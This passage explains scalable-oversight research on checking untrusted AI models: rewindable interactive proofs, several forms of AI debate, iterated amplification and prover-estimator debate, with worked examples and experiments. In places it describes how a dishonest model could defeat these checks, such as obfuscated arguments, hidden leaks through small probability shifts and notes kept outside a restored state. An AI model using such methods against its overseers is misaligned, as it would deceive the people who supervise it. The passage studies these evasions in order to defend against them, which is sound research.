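Chen and colleagues use cryptography to avoid this problem in a second protocol. The model puts all its questions and answers into a hash tree, which condenses them into one short string and later lets the model prove what any single entry was. The model then proves that it knows a list that matches the string and leads to the claimed output. Finally, the overseer opens 2/ε random entries, or 200 if ε is 1%, and checks them with the expert. The number of checks does not depend on *d* because the string fixes every level at once. The protocol is sound only against provers that cannot break the hash function.

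A third protocol needs one oracle query and no robustness, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that can answer at points like (3, 10, 7). Anyone who has a complete database can extend it to such a polynomial, but nobody can do this when the oracle is a human expert such as a lawyer.

Dependence also makes it harder for a task to be robust. Both papers count an answer as false only if it is wrong for the question that the altered computation asks. If a false answer says that Lee is free on Monday, the task then asks the venue about Monday. The venue's answers count as true, although the task should not have asked about Monday. One early false answer can therefore redirect every later question. In the search through 1,023 names in alphabetical order, a false reply at the first lookup can send the search into the wrong half, making the result wrong even if the other nine replies are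 true.

### Restoring the model before each question

An overseer who runs the model can replace checksums and hash trees with something simpler. Guan and colleagues start from a type of protocol called an interactive oracle proof, in which the prover writes very long messages and the verifier reads only a few symbols of each. These proofs are cheap for both sides, but the messages are too long to send. If the verifier simply asked for the symbols it wanted, the prover could shape its second reply to fit the first question. In a rewindable interactive proof, the model computes each long message and keeps it:

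1. The model carries out the task and records every answer from the oracle and every intermediate result. It encodes the record with an error-correcting code, so that any two different records have encodings that differ in many places. This encoding is its first long message.
2. The overseer saves the model's state.
3. The overseer sends a random challenge, and the model computes another long message to help show that the record follows the rules of the task and ends in the claimed output. The overseer saves the state again, and they repeat this step. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the task's size.
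4. Whenever the overseer wants to read a symbol, it restores the model to its state just after it computed the message in question, and asks for that symbol alone.
5. The overseer picks about 1.8/ε of the task's oracle queries at random and recovers the recorded question and answer for each from the encoding, with the model's help. It puts those questions to the oracle.
6. The overseer accepts if the proof holds up and every recorded answer agrees with the oracle.

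Saving a model's state fixes the reply that the restored model would give to every possible question, as with saved copies of a debater. Together, these replies form one complete message, so a cheating model can do no better than a prover who wrote that message down. This holds even if the overseer chooses each symbol to read after seeing the previous ones.

A few random lookups in an unencoded record would almost never find one wrong step among a billion right ones. The encoding makes the error easier to detect because even one wrong step puts the encoded record far from the encoding of every valid record, and a few reads are likely to reveal this.

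The overseer may accept a false output because an invalid record passes or because it recovers the wrong symbols, each with probability at most 1/12. Its random checks may also all land on true answers, with probability at most 1/6. The total probability of accepting a false output is therefore at most 1/3. For ε = 1%, one run takes 180 oracle queries. Seven runs, with the model restored to its initial state before each, reduce this probability to at most 1 in 2,187.

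Guan and colleagues prove that this works for every task that is ε-robust on the given input, provided that each question to the oracle is short. An honest model always passes, and a cheating model passes a single run with probability at most one third, even with unlimited computing power. The overseer doesn't need a second, truthful model. The number of oracle queries is on the order of 1/ε regardless of how many levels of dependence the task has, because the saved state fixes the answers at all levels together. The honest model's work is proportional to the size of the task, while the overseer's work depends mainly on ε and the length of the input and output.

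The overseer has to read the full task description once, because two tasks that differ in a single step can give different outputs. It can reuse this preparation for every later input, which suits training, where a model performs the same task many times.

| Protocol | What stops the model from changing its answers | Oracle queries, ignoring smaller factors | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, with checksums | A checksum of each level, sent at the start | *d*/ε | Any prover |
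| Chen and colleagues, with a hash tree | A short string that binds the model to the whole list | 1/ε | Provers that cannot break the hash function |
| Guan and colleagues | Restoring a saved state before each question | 1/ε | Any prover that keeps nothing outside the saved state |

Two provers who cannot communicate could replace the restored model, but the check would be weaker. In the usual method, the first prover answers all the questions and the second answers one of them, chosen at random. If there are 100 questions and the original proof rejects a false claim two-thirds of the time, rewinding keeps that rate, while the two-prover version guarantees only a 1 in 150 chance of rejecting the claim.

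### What the experiments measured

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on handwritten digits from MNIST, which Irving and colleagues had used for a debate experiment. The oracle was a small classifier that predicts a digit from only six of an image's nonzero pixels. It is correct on 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The task is to run the classifier on many random views of one image and output whether more than half of its predictions match a proposed digit.

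The experiment used 50 images and between 2<sup>8</sup> (256) and 2<sup>26</sup> (about 67 million) views of each. The median robustness was between 30% and 32% at every number of views. With the chance of accepting a false output set below one in a trillion, the overseer needed a median of about 76 oracle queries, and this median stayed between 74 and 80 as the number of views grew. That is close to the 77 queries calculated for random spot checks at a robustness of 31%. If the robustness had been 1%, the same certainty would have taken about 2,830 queries.

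For 256 views, the overseer's computing time was almost 7,000 times that of running the task. Checking became faster than running the task at about seven million views, and at 67 million it took about an eighth as long, 1.9 milliseconds against 15.5. The protocol would compare better in its intended use, because in this test the classifier's answers were already in a table, where looking one up takes a fraction of a nanosecond. If each answer took a person one minute, checking would save three hours even at 256 views, because it needs only 76 answers. At the larger sizes, the honest prover's work was about 60 times that of running the task.

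The second experiment involved no oracle. Guan and colleagues took Flock, a fast existing system for proving that a computer has evaluated a hash function correctly many times, and replaced its cryptography with rewinding. The prover became 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. For the largest instance, proving time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds. The prover no longer had to hash its long messages, and it could leave part of the encoding unfinished until the overseer asked for it.

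The rest of the gain came from a weaker security requirement. Flock's challenges come from a hash, so a cheating prover can retry many times in private, and each attempt must be extremely unlikely to succeed. A model that the overseer questions directly gets only one attempt per run, and the overseer sees it.

These results are better evidence of the protocol's overhead than of its usefulness. Guan and colleagues point out that checking a simple majority doesn't require a prover, since the overseer could estimate it by asking the classifier about roughly the same number of random views. The protocol is needed when a task processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the experiment did neither. The 50 images were also chosen for their lopsided votes, with a robustness of at least 1/8 at the smallest size. The prover was a program written for the purpose, not a language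 model.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The guarantee holds only if restoring the model erases everything it learned after the saved point. Suppose a model can write to a notes file that the overseer doesn't restore. The overseer asks for symbol 12, restores the model and asks for symbol 40. If the model wrote down the first question, it can make the second answer fit the first.

The overseer can rewind a model that only reads and writes text by deleting the later text and reusing the same random numbers. An agent with a browser or a shared folder is harder to rewind. Guan and colleagues suggest trusted hardware or virtual machines whose whole state the overseer can save, but the overseer still could not restore the internet. Their overhead estimates also leave out restoration, although with a real model the overseer would have to copy its state before every query.

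The theory also treats the expert as a fixed function that the honest model can consult as often as it likes. A real model would have to predict the expert's answers, and honest errors could make it fail the spot checks. If a single mismatch means rejection, a model that predicts the expert correctly 99% of the time has only a 4.9% chance of passing 300 checks. The overseer could tolerate a few mismatches, but would then need more checks to tell honest errors from lies.

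In both papers, the overseer has a complete description of the task but lacks the time or computing power to carry it out. It knows which questions the task requires asking the expert and how the answers combine. An organizer checking a timetable is in this position, but someone who asks a model for a research plan is not, because nobody can write down the procedure that produces a good one. If the model supplies the procedure, the proof shows only that the output follows from that procedure. Chen and colleagues list tasks that people don't know how to do as an open problem.

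Chen and colleagues also leave open which realistic tasks are robust. One of their examples is a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct in a lawyer's judgment. Taken literally, this task is not robust, because if one of 1,000 passages is bad, a single false answer is enough to make the contract pass. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

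Redundancy protects against honest mistakes, but here it does not reduce the checking required. If five lawyers judge each of the 1,000 passages, three false answers out of 5,000 can hide the bad passage, and the overseer must check more than 3,100 answers for a 95% chance of finding any of the three. Asking one lawyer about every passage takes only 1,000 questions.

The overseer also needs to know how robust the task is. Guan and colleagues could calculate this exactly for a majority vote, but that may not be possible for more complicated tasks. If an overseer plans 300 checks for a robustness of 1% and the true figure is 0.1%, there may be a 74% chance of missing every false answer.

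In the example of the company's records, a single email among 500 pages might be the only evidence of a bribe. If the model claims there was no bribe, an expert who reads 300 of the pages at random will miss the email 40% of the time. A second model that had read the records and whose goal was to expose the bribe could name the page, and the expert would need to read only that page.

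## Two debaters narrowing a dispute to a single step

A debater can settle some disputes by pointing to a single piece of evidence, such as an email about a bribe. Other disputes are harder to settle because the claim rests on a long chain of steps, each depending on the one before. Two debaters can narrow such a dispute through a series of questions, each chosen based on the previous answer, until one step remains for the judge to check.

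### The halving game

Suppose a computation takes 2<sup>20</sup> steps, or 1,048,576, and the judge has time to check one. Alice claims to know the state in which it ends, a state being everything the computer has in memory at one moment. Bob disagrees. They accept the same starting state and the same rule for getting from one state to the next. Irving and colleagues describe a game that settles the matter:

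1. Alice gives the state at the midpoint, after 524,288 steps.
2. Bob says which half contains an error.
3. Alice gives the state at the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and they continue in this way.
4. After 20 rounds the disputed stretch is one step long. The judge applies the rule to the state before it and checks whether the result is the state Alice gave after it.

If Alice's final state is wrong, then in every round at least one half contains an error, because correct steps from a correct state cannot lead to a wrong one. Bob can find that half by running the computation himself. If her final state is right, she can give the true state each time, and Bob will have no error to find.

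An eight-step computation shows how a lying debater might try to avoid being caught. It starts at 1, and each step multiplies the number by 3, adds 1 and takes the remainder after dividing by 101. It ends at 44, but Alice claims 45.

| Steps taken | True state | Alice's state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 61 | 61 |
| 6 | 83 | 27 |
| 8 | 44 | 45 |

Alice gives the true midpoint, 20, so Bob picks the second half. She then works backwards from 45 and gives 27 as the state after six steps, because two steps from 27 do lead to 45. The last two steps are correct, so Bob picks the stretch from 20 to 27. Alice gives the true state after five steps, 61, and Bob picks the step from 61 to 27. The judge multiplies 61 by 3 and adds 1 to get 184, which leaves a remainder of 83, not 27, and rules against her. If she had said 76, which does lead to 27, Bob would have picked the step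 from 20 to 76, and the judge would have got 61, not 76.

Alice's answers depend on Bob's earlier questions, but this does not help her, because each state she gives becomes an endpoint that she has to defend. She can move the error but not remove it. The argument works only if the states are short enough to write out in full.

Bob's questions have to depend on Alice's answers. If he made his 20 choices at random beforehand and Alice had hidden a single false step, he would reach it with a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, no better than checking one step at random.

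### What the game can settle

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A computer with 1,000 bits of memory has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible states, and a computation that returned to an earlier state would loop forever. Any computation that finishes therefore takes fewer than 2<sup>1000</sup> steps, so 1,000 rounds are enough to narrow a dispute about it to one step. Alice writes one 1,000-bit state per round, for a total of a million bits.

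This is the idea behind the main theorem of Irving and colleagues, usually written

DEBATE = PSPACE.

For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that perfect play over a polynomial number of statements gives the right answer. The proof starts from a standard description of PSPACE problems, in which the answer is yes if there is a first statement such that for every reply there is a further statement, and so on, such that the sequence of statements passes a simple test. Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for every" choices. Each statement adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy, and letting the number of statements grow polynomially with the length of the question gives PSPACE.

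The halving method also applies to counting. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must say how many are below 512, which leaves the rest between 512 and 1,023. At least one of these two counts is wrong, so Bob points to a false one and Alice must divide that range the same way. After ten rounds, they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge has only added a few pairs of numbers and tested one number for primality.

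Debate avoids the algebra of sum-check, but one of the debaters must be able to find the error. Nobody could find it among 2<sup>1000</sup> steps, so the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Fewer rounds and longer messages

Alice can save rounds by giving more than one intermediate state at a time. If she gives 31, she divides the computation into 32 stretches and Bob picks one of them. For 2<sup>20</sup> steps the choices include:

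| States Alice gives in each round | Rounds | States she gives in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 31 | 4 | 124 |
| 1,023 | 2 | 2,046 |
| 1,048,575 | 1 | 1,048,575 |

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking the training of AI models. A client gives the same training job to two or more companies that it does not trust. If they return different models, a referee with little computing power looks for the point where their computations first differed. The idea of using binary search for this came from Canetti and colleagues, who applied it to ordinary computer programs.

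In the Verde system, the companies send the referee hashes of the model's state at intervals during training. There are fewer than 100 hashes, which is so little data that the referee requests them all at once instead of repeatedly halving the disputed stretch. The companies then rerun the first stretch on which they disagree, recording more states within it, until the dispute has narrowed to one training step. A second phase narrows it to one operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee performs that operation itself, using about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

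If each company records 20 states per level, it has to repeat less than 6% of the training. With 100 states it repeats less than 1.1%, but for a model with eight billion parameters the storage rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. The client gets the right model if at least one company is honest. If all of them cheat, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that company's false result.

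Honest companies must also get identical results, which ordinary hardware does not ensure. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order, which made training and running a model with one billion parameters about 60% slower. The problem is worse for human judgment, because two honest experts can disagree and there is no comparable way to make their answers match.

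The bottom row of the table is the single-step challenge. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to one faulty step, and the judge checks that step. The debaters no longer go back and forth. Bob still chooses the step after reading what Alice wrote, and as with any fixed record, she must finish writing before he points.

The challenger also has to commit to a claim. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater says that Lemma 23.8 contains the *first* mistake. If the other shows that the lemma follows from earlier results, the challenger cannot then say the mistake is in one of those results, because the original claim implied that everything before Lemma 23.8 was correct.

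### How few bits the judge has to read

A judge in a single-step challenge reads almost none of what Alice writes. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced debate query complexity to measure how little a judge needs to read. Let *f* be a function that gives the correct yes-or-no answer to a question for each input of *n* bits. The debate query complexity of *f*, or DQC(*f*), is the smallest number of bits a judge can read and still always decide correctly when the debater on the right side plays well. The judge may read bits of both the input and the debate, choosing each one after seeing the one before. The debate can be any length, and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

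Their main bound concerns circuits. A circuit computes *f* with gates, each of which combines two bits into one, for example by outputting 1 only if both are 1. If a circuit with *s* gates computes *f*, then

DQC(*f*) ≤ log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3.

The proof is a single-step challenge. Suppose Alice claims that *f* is 0 and Bob claims that it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate, which takes log<sub>2</sub> *s* bits.
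3. The judge reads the name, then the output Alice gave for that gate and its two input bits. These come from Alice's list or from the original input.
4. Bob wins if the output does not follow from the two inputs, or if he has named the last gate and Alice herself wrote 1 for it. Otherwise Alice wins.

If *f* is 0, Alice can write the correct value for every gate, and Bob cannot win by naming any of them. If *f* is 1, she must either write 1 for the last gate or write a wrong value somewhere. The first wrong value, in the order the circuit computes, is at a gate whose inputs are both correct. That value does not follow from the inputs, so Bob can win by naming that gate.

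In a second protocol, the debaters walk through the circuit from the last gate towards the inputs, taking turns to choose which of a gate's two inputs to follow. The judge reads every choice and then one input bit, for a total of at most the circuit's depth plus one. This works well for shallow circuits. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge reads up to 1,001 bits in the walk, compared with 23 in the single-step challenge. However, the debaters write only about a thousand bits in the walk, while the single-step challenge requires Alice to write a million.

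Brown-Cohen and colleagues then characterise every problem that a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*:

PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)}.

PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus polynomial-length advice that may depend on the length of the input but not on its content. One direction of the proof starts from an ordinary debate about a PSPACE problem, in which a polynomial-time judge would read everything. After the debate, Alice writes out the computation that judge would use to reach a verdict, Bob points to one faulty gate in it, and the real judge checks only that gate.

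In the other direction, a judge who reads *a* log *n* bits can look at only about *n*<sup>*a*</sup> different positions, by the same tree count that limits how much follow-ups can save. The debaters can leave out every round the judge would never look at, which makes the debate polynomially long, and a table can list what the judge does after each possible sequence of bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for problems in PSPACE, the number of queries the judge needs is at most a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the input length, and the multiple depends on the problem. Their conclusion says that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But 20 is log<sub>2</sub> of a million, the least that any judge needs when the answer depends on every bit. If the judge's own computation needs a circuit of 10<sup>12</sup> gates, the bound is 43 bits.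 That is still very few, but a person has to understand the bits as well as read them, and counting queries leaves out that effort.

### A fixed reading list against a pointer

The judge in the single-step challenge reads adaptively, because Bob's message determines which gate to look up. A judge who must choose all positions before reading anything loses nearly all the benefit of the debate.

A circuit with 1,024 gates can compute the function that is 1 only if all 1,025 input bits are 1. A judge who follows Bob's pointer to one gate therefore reads 13 bits, 10 for the pointer and 3 for the gate's two inputs and output. A judge with a fixed reading list must read all 1,025 input bits.

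To see why, suppose the list leaves out bit 700. One possible input is all 1s, and another is identical except for a 0 at position 700. Suppose Bob argues as he honestly would for the first input and Alice argues as she honestly would for the second. The same exchange can then occur for either input, and in both cases the debater on the right side has played perfectly. A judge who never looks at bit 700 sees the same thing both times and gives the same verdict, which is wrong for one of the inputs.

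The same argument applies to any function and to every input bit on which its answer depends, however much of the debate the list includes. A judge who reads all 1,025 input bits needs no debate, so debate does not help a judge with a fixed list on this task.

Follow-up questions cannot bring the number of bits the judge reads much below 13, because at least 11 are necessary. Ten adaptive reads can reach at most 1,023 positions, too few to cover 1,025 input bits. For this function, a simpler debate needs 12. Alice names the position of a 0 in 11 bits, and the judge reads those bits and the input bit at that position. This simpler debate does not work for a function such as whether the number of 1s is odd, where no single input bit proves the answer, but the single-step challenge still takes 13.

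A fixed list must be long even if the judge draws it at random. If the judge accepts a one-third chance of error on every input, each of the 1,025 bits must be on the list at least a third of the time, so the list needs at least 342 bits. For judges who can follow up, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that randomness reduces the lower limit of log<sub>2</sub> *n* by at most about three bits.

The pointer helps because debaters can make claims about intermediate results. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied simpler debates in which each debater can reveal only one fact about the world per turn. They proved that truth wins if the answer depends on no more facts than the debate has rounds, since either debater can then reveal all of them alone. Such a debate needs 1,025 rounds to guarantee the right answer about whether 1,025 bits contain an odd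 number of 1s. In a single-step challenge, Alice has to state whether the count is odd after each bit, and Bob can refute a wrong answer by pointing to one of these statements.

### Debaters who have only limited time

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked what happens when the honest debater is a real model and cannot run a computation with 2<sup>1000</sup> steps. They called a debate doubly efficient if the honest debater does little more work than the task itself requires, while the judge does far less and asks the oracle only a few questions. The dishonest debater may have unlimited time.

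The halving game meets this standard for any task that finishes in a reasonable number of steps. With 2<sup>20</sup> steps, Alice runs the computation once. Bob reruns the disputed stretch in every round, but the stretch halves each time, so he runs about two million steps in total. The judge reads 20 states and asks the oracle at most one question. In the single-step challenge, the judge's time no longer depends on how much memory the task uses, and instead grows with the length of one oracle question times the logarithm of the number of steps.

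Unlike the spot checks with a single prover, neither protocol requires the task to be robust, because Bob can point to the one answer that matters.

The task also doesn't need a known procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students, without saying how to find out. Alice writes a plan, such as collecting studies, discarding those with clear flaws and analysing the rest, and justifies it step by step. The disputed computation is then to check each step of the justification and carry out the plan. This extends debate to research plans that a proof from a single prover could not cover, but only if people with enough time could check the whole written argument.

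As with a single prover, a real model would have to predict the oracle's answers instead of looking them up. During training, people answer only the judge's questions. Once the model is in use, people answer no questions, and users rely on Alice's output unless Bob objects.

Training may never find a good honest strategy, even if one exists. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, model debaters who don't know the judge's standards and must learn them from its verdicts. They construct cases in which debaters who try to beat each other never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. For any constant *d*, they also give problems that a learner can master with *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but on which *k* wrong verdicts can force on the order of *dk* mistakes.

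### Steps that depend on chance

Irving and colleagues had noticed that the halving game fails when the steps are random. Suppose a computation tosses a coin 1,000 times and Alice reports 1,000 heads. That result is practically impossible, but each toss is plausible on its own, so Bob has no faulty step to point to. The same problem arises when human judges sometimes answer yes and sometimes no to the same question.

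Brown-Cohen and colleagues solved this in 2023 by making Alice state probabilities and taking the choice of outcomes away from her:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1, given the earlier bits on which it depends.
2. Alice and Bob each ask a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so that 0.70 and 0.55 give 0.25.
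3. The next bit is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the debate at any point and dispute the latest probability. The judge then puts that one question to the oracle many times and rules against Alice if her figure is off by more than a set margin.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit is the verdict.

If even one of the two numbers is truly random, the result is random too, so Alice can't force 1,000 heads. The judge accepts with probability at least 3/5 if the correct computation outputs yes at least two-thirds of the time, and with probability at most 2/5 if it outputs yes less than one-third of the time. The judge can widen this gap by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict.

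The number of questions the judge asks the oracle does not depend on the length of the computation, but it is on the order of *K*², where a change of at most δ in the oracle's probabilities can change the probability of a yes by at most *K*δ. The constants in the proof are so large that even for *K* = 1, the margin is 1/600 and the judge asks the disputed question about 20 million times. A tighter analysis might reduce this number, but for now the protocol is a theoretical result and not a plan for human raters.

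Some tasks are also too sensitive for the bound to help. Suppose the output is yes only if all of 1,000 reviewers approve, and each approves independently with probability 0.999. The probability of a yes is about 37%. Raising each reviewer's probability to 1 would make it 100%, so *K* is at least 632 and *K*² is at least about 400,000, far more than the 1,000 questions in the task itself.

Holland and colleagues found that Alice can use small shifts within the judge's margin in this protocol to convey a hidden fact. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the winning debater truthfully chooses evidence suggesting that neglected maintenance caused the damage. For *K* = 1, a shift of less than 1/2,400 keeps her chance of winning within 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the correct computation outputs yes. The leaked information grows at least in proportion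 to the number of rounds times the square of the shift, until the judge could infer the whole fact.

With a shift this small, the product reaches 1 only after 5.76 million rounds, so the leak is slow. Larger shifts leak faster, but Bob is more likely to catch them. The proposed remedy lets Bob challenge the average error over the last *W* rounds. To catch a shift of 1/2,400, *W* must be at least 256, and the judge must then consult the oracle about every one of those rounds. Alice wins at most 1 in 150 debates if she shifts her reports this much, but if she is honest she still wins at least 3/5 of the debates in which she is right. However, positive and negative errors cancel in the average, so a debater could keep it near zero by shifting some reports up and others down in a prearranged pattern.

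### Splitting a question without an opponent

An overseer can also break a problem into pieces without a debate. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train a model like this, called iterated amplification. To answer a hard question, the overseer asks a copy of the model a useful sub-question, gets an answer, asks another, and answers the original question after a fixed number of sub-questions. The model then learns to give the overseer's final answer directly. The improved model helps the overseer with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

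The overseer may ask the sub-questions all at once or one after another, and whether this matters depends on the problem. In one of the five small tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, the model has a table of values for six-bit strings and must add up the values for every string that fits a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where a star can be either bit. The overseer can ask for the sums for 00\*1\*\* and 01\*1\*\* at once and add them, because neither question depends on the answer to the other.

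In the other task, a rule sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and the question is where a given number ends up after 64 applications. The overseer can ask where it is after 32 applications, then where 32 more would take the result. The second question depends on the first answer. An overseer who had to send all the questions together would need 64, one for each possible midpoint.

The midpoint serves the same purpose as in the halving game, but here the overseer asks about both halves and trusts the answers. The process can also take longer without an opponent. Irving and colleagues note that two statements are enough in their vacation example if the judge can compare any two destinations, because a rival only has to name a better one. With amplification, the overseer has to compare the candidates in a tree whose depth grows logarithmically with their number. However, each sub-question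 goes to an independent copy, which has no stake in the answer to the original question.

Christiano and colleagues found that the model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of answered questions. But the overseer was a short program that always divided the task correctly. They state that the experiments give no evidence on whether people can do the same with real problems.

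William Saunders and colleagues at the research organization Ought (2020) ran an experiment with people to test the related assumption that judges who each see only one step of an argument can together evaluate it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with a few subclaims, each backed by quotations, and a second expert added quotations against them. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim counted as true only if every step passed.

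Without argument, participants guessed right for 20 of 51 claims. With subclaims and quotations, 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones were accepted under the best settings, an accuracy of 69%. However, the team chose these settings after seeing the results, and three other settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

Some of the errors came from cutting the argument into pieces. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The review as a whole made clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation did. In other cases the subclaims seemed to support the claim but left out an essential part of it. The second expert could see the gap but could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and no quotation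 could show that something was missing.

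## When neither debater can find the error

In the halving game, Bob finds the faulty half by running the computation himself. Suppose he can't. He knows that Alice's conclusion is false, perhaps because another method gave a different answer, but not which of her steps is wrong. He still has to pick a half in every round, and one wrong pick can leave only sound steps to debate.

Beth Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a physics debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without energy losses, both jets travel equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, that one jet goes farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the error.

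### Losing half the errors in every round

Barnes and colleagues use a counting problem to show how such an argument wins. Suppose an archive holds 1,048,576 records, and the question is how many of them mention a certain company. Both debaters can count these records exactly in blocks of up to 1,024. For larger blocks they can only estimate, except that they know the total for the whole archive. Alice claims 32 more than the true total.

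Alice now has to say how many of these records are in each half of the archive. She estimates the number in each half, but the two estimates add up to less than her claimed total, so she adds half of the shortfall to each. Each count is now about 16 too high. Bob uses the same method of estimating, so both counts look equally inflated to him. He picks one half at random and leaves about 16 errors behind in the other.

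After five rounds, the debaters have a block of 32,768 records and a count that is about one too high. A single error can be in only one half, so Bob has a 50% chance of losing it in each of the next five rounds. In about one debate in 32, he reaches a block that he can count and that still contains the error. In general, if an argument contains *k* errors, about *k*/2<sup>*m*</sup> of them remain after *m* uninformed choices. Once *m* exceeds log<sub>2</sub> *k*, which is 5 here, there are probably none left.

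Repeating the debate helps only if there are many errors. With 32 errors, Bob needs 95 debates for a 95% chance of catching Alice. If her total is only one too high, he needs 3,067, so counting all 1,024 blocks would be less work.

Alice also needs a good method of estimating. If her estimates for small blocks are often off by a few records, they add new errors, and Bob will probably find one when he counts the last block. However, an honest Alice who knew the total but not how it divides among the blocks would also have to guess, and Bob could catch her the same way.

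### How to build an obfuscated argument

An obfuscated argument is one that both debaters know to be wrong, but whose few faulty steps lie among so many sound ones that neither debater can find them. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building one out of formal logic. Their example amounts to the following. To support a statement S, Alice picks a statement D that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

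- S or D is true.
- If D is true, then S is true.

Together the two claims imply S. If S is true, both claims are true. If S is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on D, which neither debater can settle. Alice then supports each claim in the same way with a new D. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and if S is false, exactly one of them is false.

Alice looks for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying.

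A judge can't reject long arguments that depend on every step, because honest ones can look the same. One honest argument the team wrote out had around 30 claims before it was half finished. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident. A dishonest opponent can also say of an honest argument what Bob says of Alice's, that it contains a mistake somewhere but he doesn't know where.

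Sometimes the two cases are easy to tell apart. Alice might claim that a 617-digit number is prime and list ranges that supposedly contain no factor. Bob has a quick test which shows that the number is not prime, but he can't find a factor. He could explain to the judge that a mistake in the short proof behind his test would be easy to find, while a factor would be hard to find, so the failure to find a factor is only weak evidence that the number is prime. The experts in the physics debates had no such explanation. They often trusted one approach over another because they had solved many similar problems.

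This evidence comes from a handful of arguments written by one team. A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless it has many flaws. Doubly-efficient debate meets the first condition by making the honest debater write out the whole argument. Anthropic (2023) proposed letting a debate end undecided when neither side makes a complete case. This keeps Alice from winning, but the judge also gets no answer when an honest argument is long and complicated.

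### Assigning probabilities instead of pointing to the flaw

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, described a protocol in which Bob no longer has to say where the flaw is. Alice is the prover, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part of her argument is to be true. The full protocol appears in a corrected version of the underlying paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*:

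1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A trusted random draw picks yes or no with Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the result matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She splits the claim into a few subclaims, with a simple rule for combining their answers.
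3. Bob gives probabilities for the answers to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be wrong together.
4. Another random draw picks answers to the subclaims according to Bob's probabilities, and the rule combines them into a 1 for yes or a 0 for no. If Alice said "too low", she gains this number minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she gains the reverse. Bob loses whatever she gains.
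5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they go back to step 2 with that subclaim as the current claim.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last claim, and this verdict replaces the random draw. A copy of Alice that has seen nothing of the debate supplies the evidence.

The stakes grow by a constant factor each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late in the debate wins more than she lost in earlier rounds.

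Suppose Alice claims that the 617-digit number is prime. Bob knows it isn't, and gives the claim a probability of 0. Alice splits the possible values of the number's smallest factor into four ranges, chosen so that neither debater knows which one contains it. For each range, she claims that the factor isn't there. Bob replies that exactly one of the four claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every random draw then contains one false claim, which is consistent with the 0 he gave the original claim, so Alice gains nothing by splitting it.

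She now has to pick a range, and Bob's probability for it is 75%. If a person could check the range immediately, saying "too low" would gain her 0.25 three times out of four and lose her 0.75 otherwise, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero, so she can't expect to gain from either answer, even though Bob doesn't know where the factor is.

Bob must state how the errors are related. If he gave each claim 75% and treated the four as independent, all four would be true 32% of the time (0.75<sup>4</sup>). That contradicts the probability of 0 he gave to all four being true, and Alice would gain 0.32 on average by saying "too low".

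In this protocol the untrusted prover, Alice, asks adaptively. She chooses which subclaim to pursue after seeing Bob's probabilities, and the human judge asks no questions. Letting a possibly dishonest prover choose is safe because she gains only from a subclaim that Bob has misjudged in a direction she can predict.

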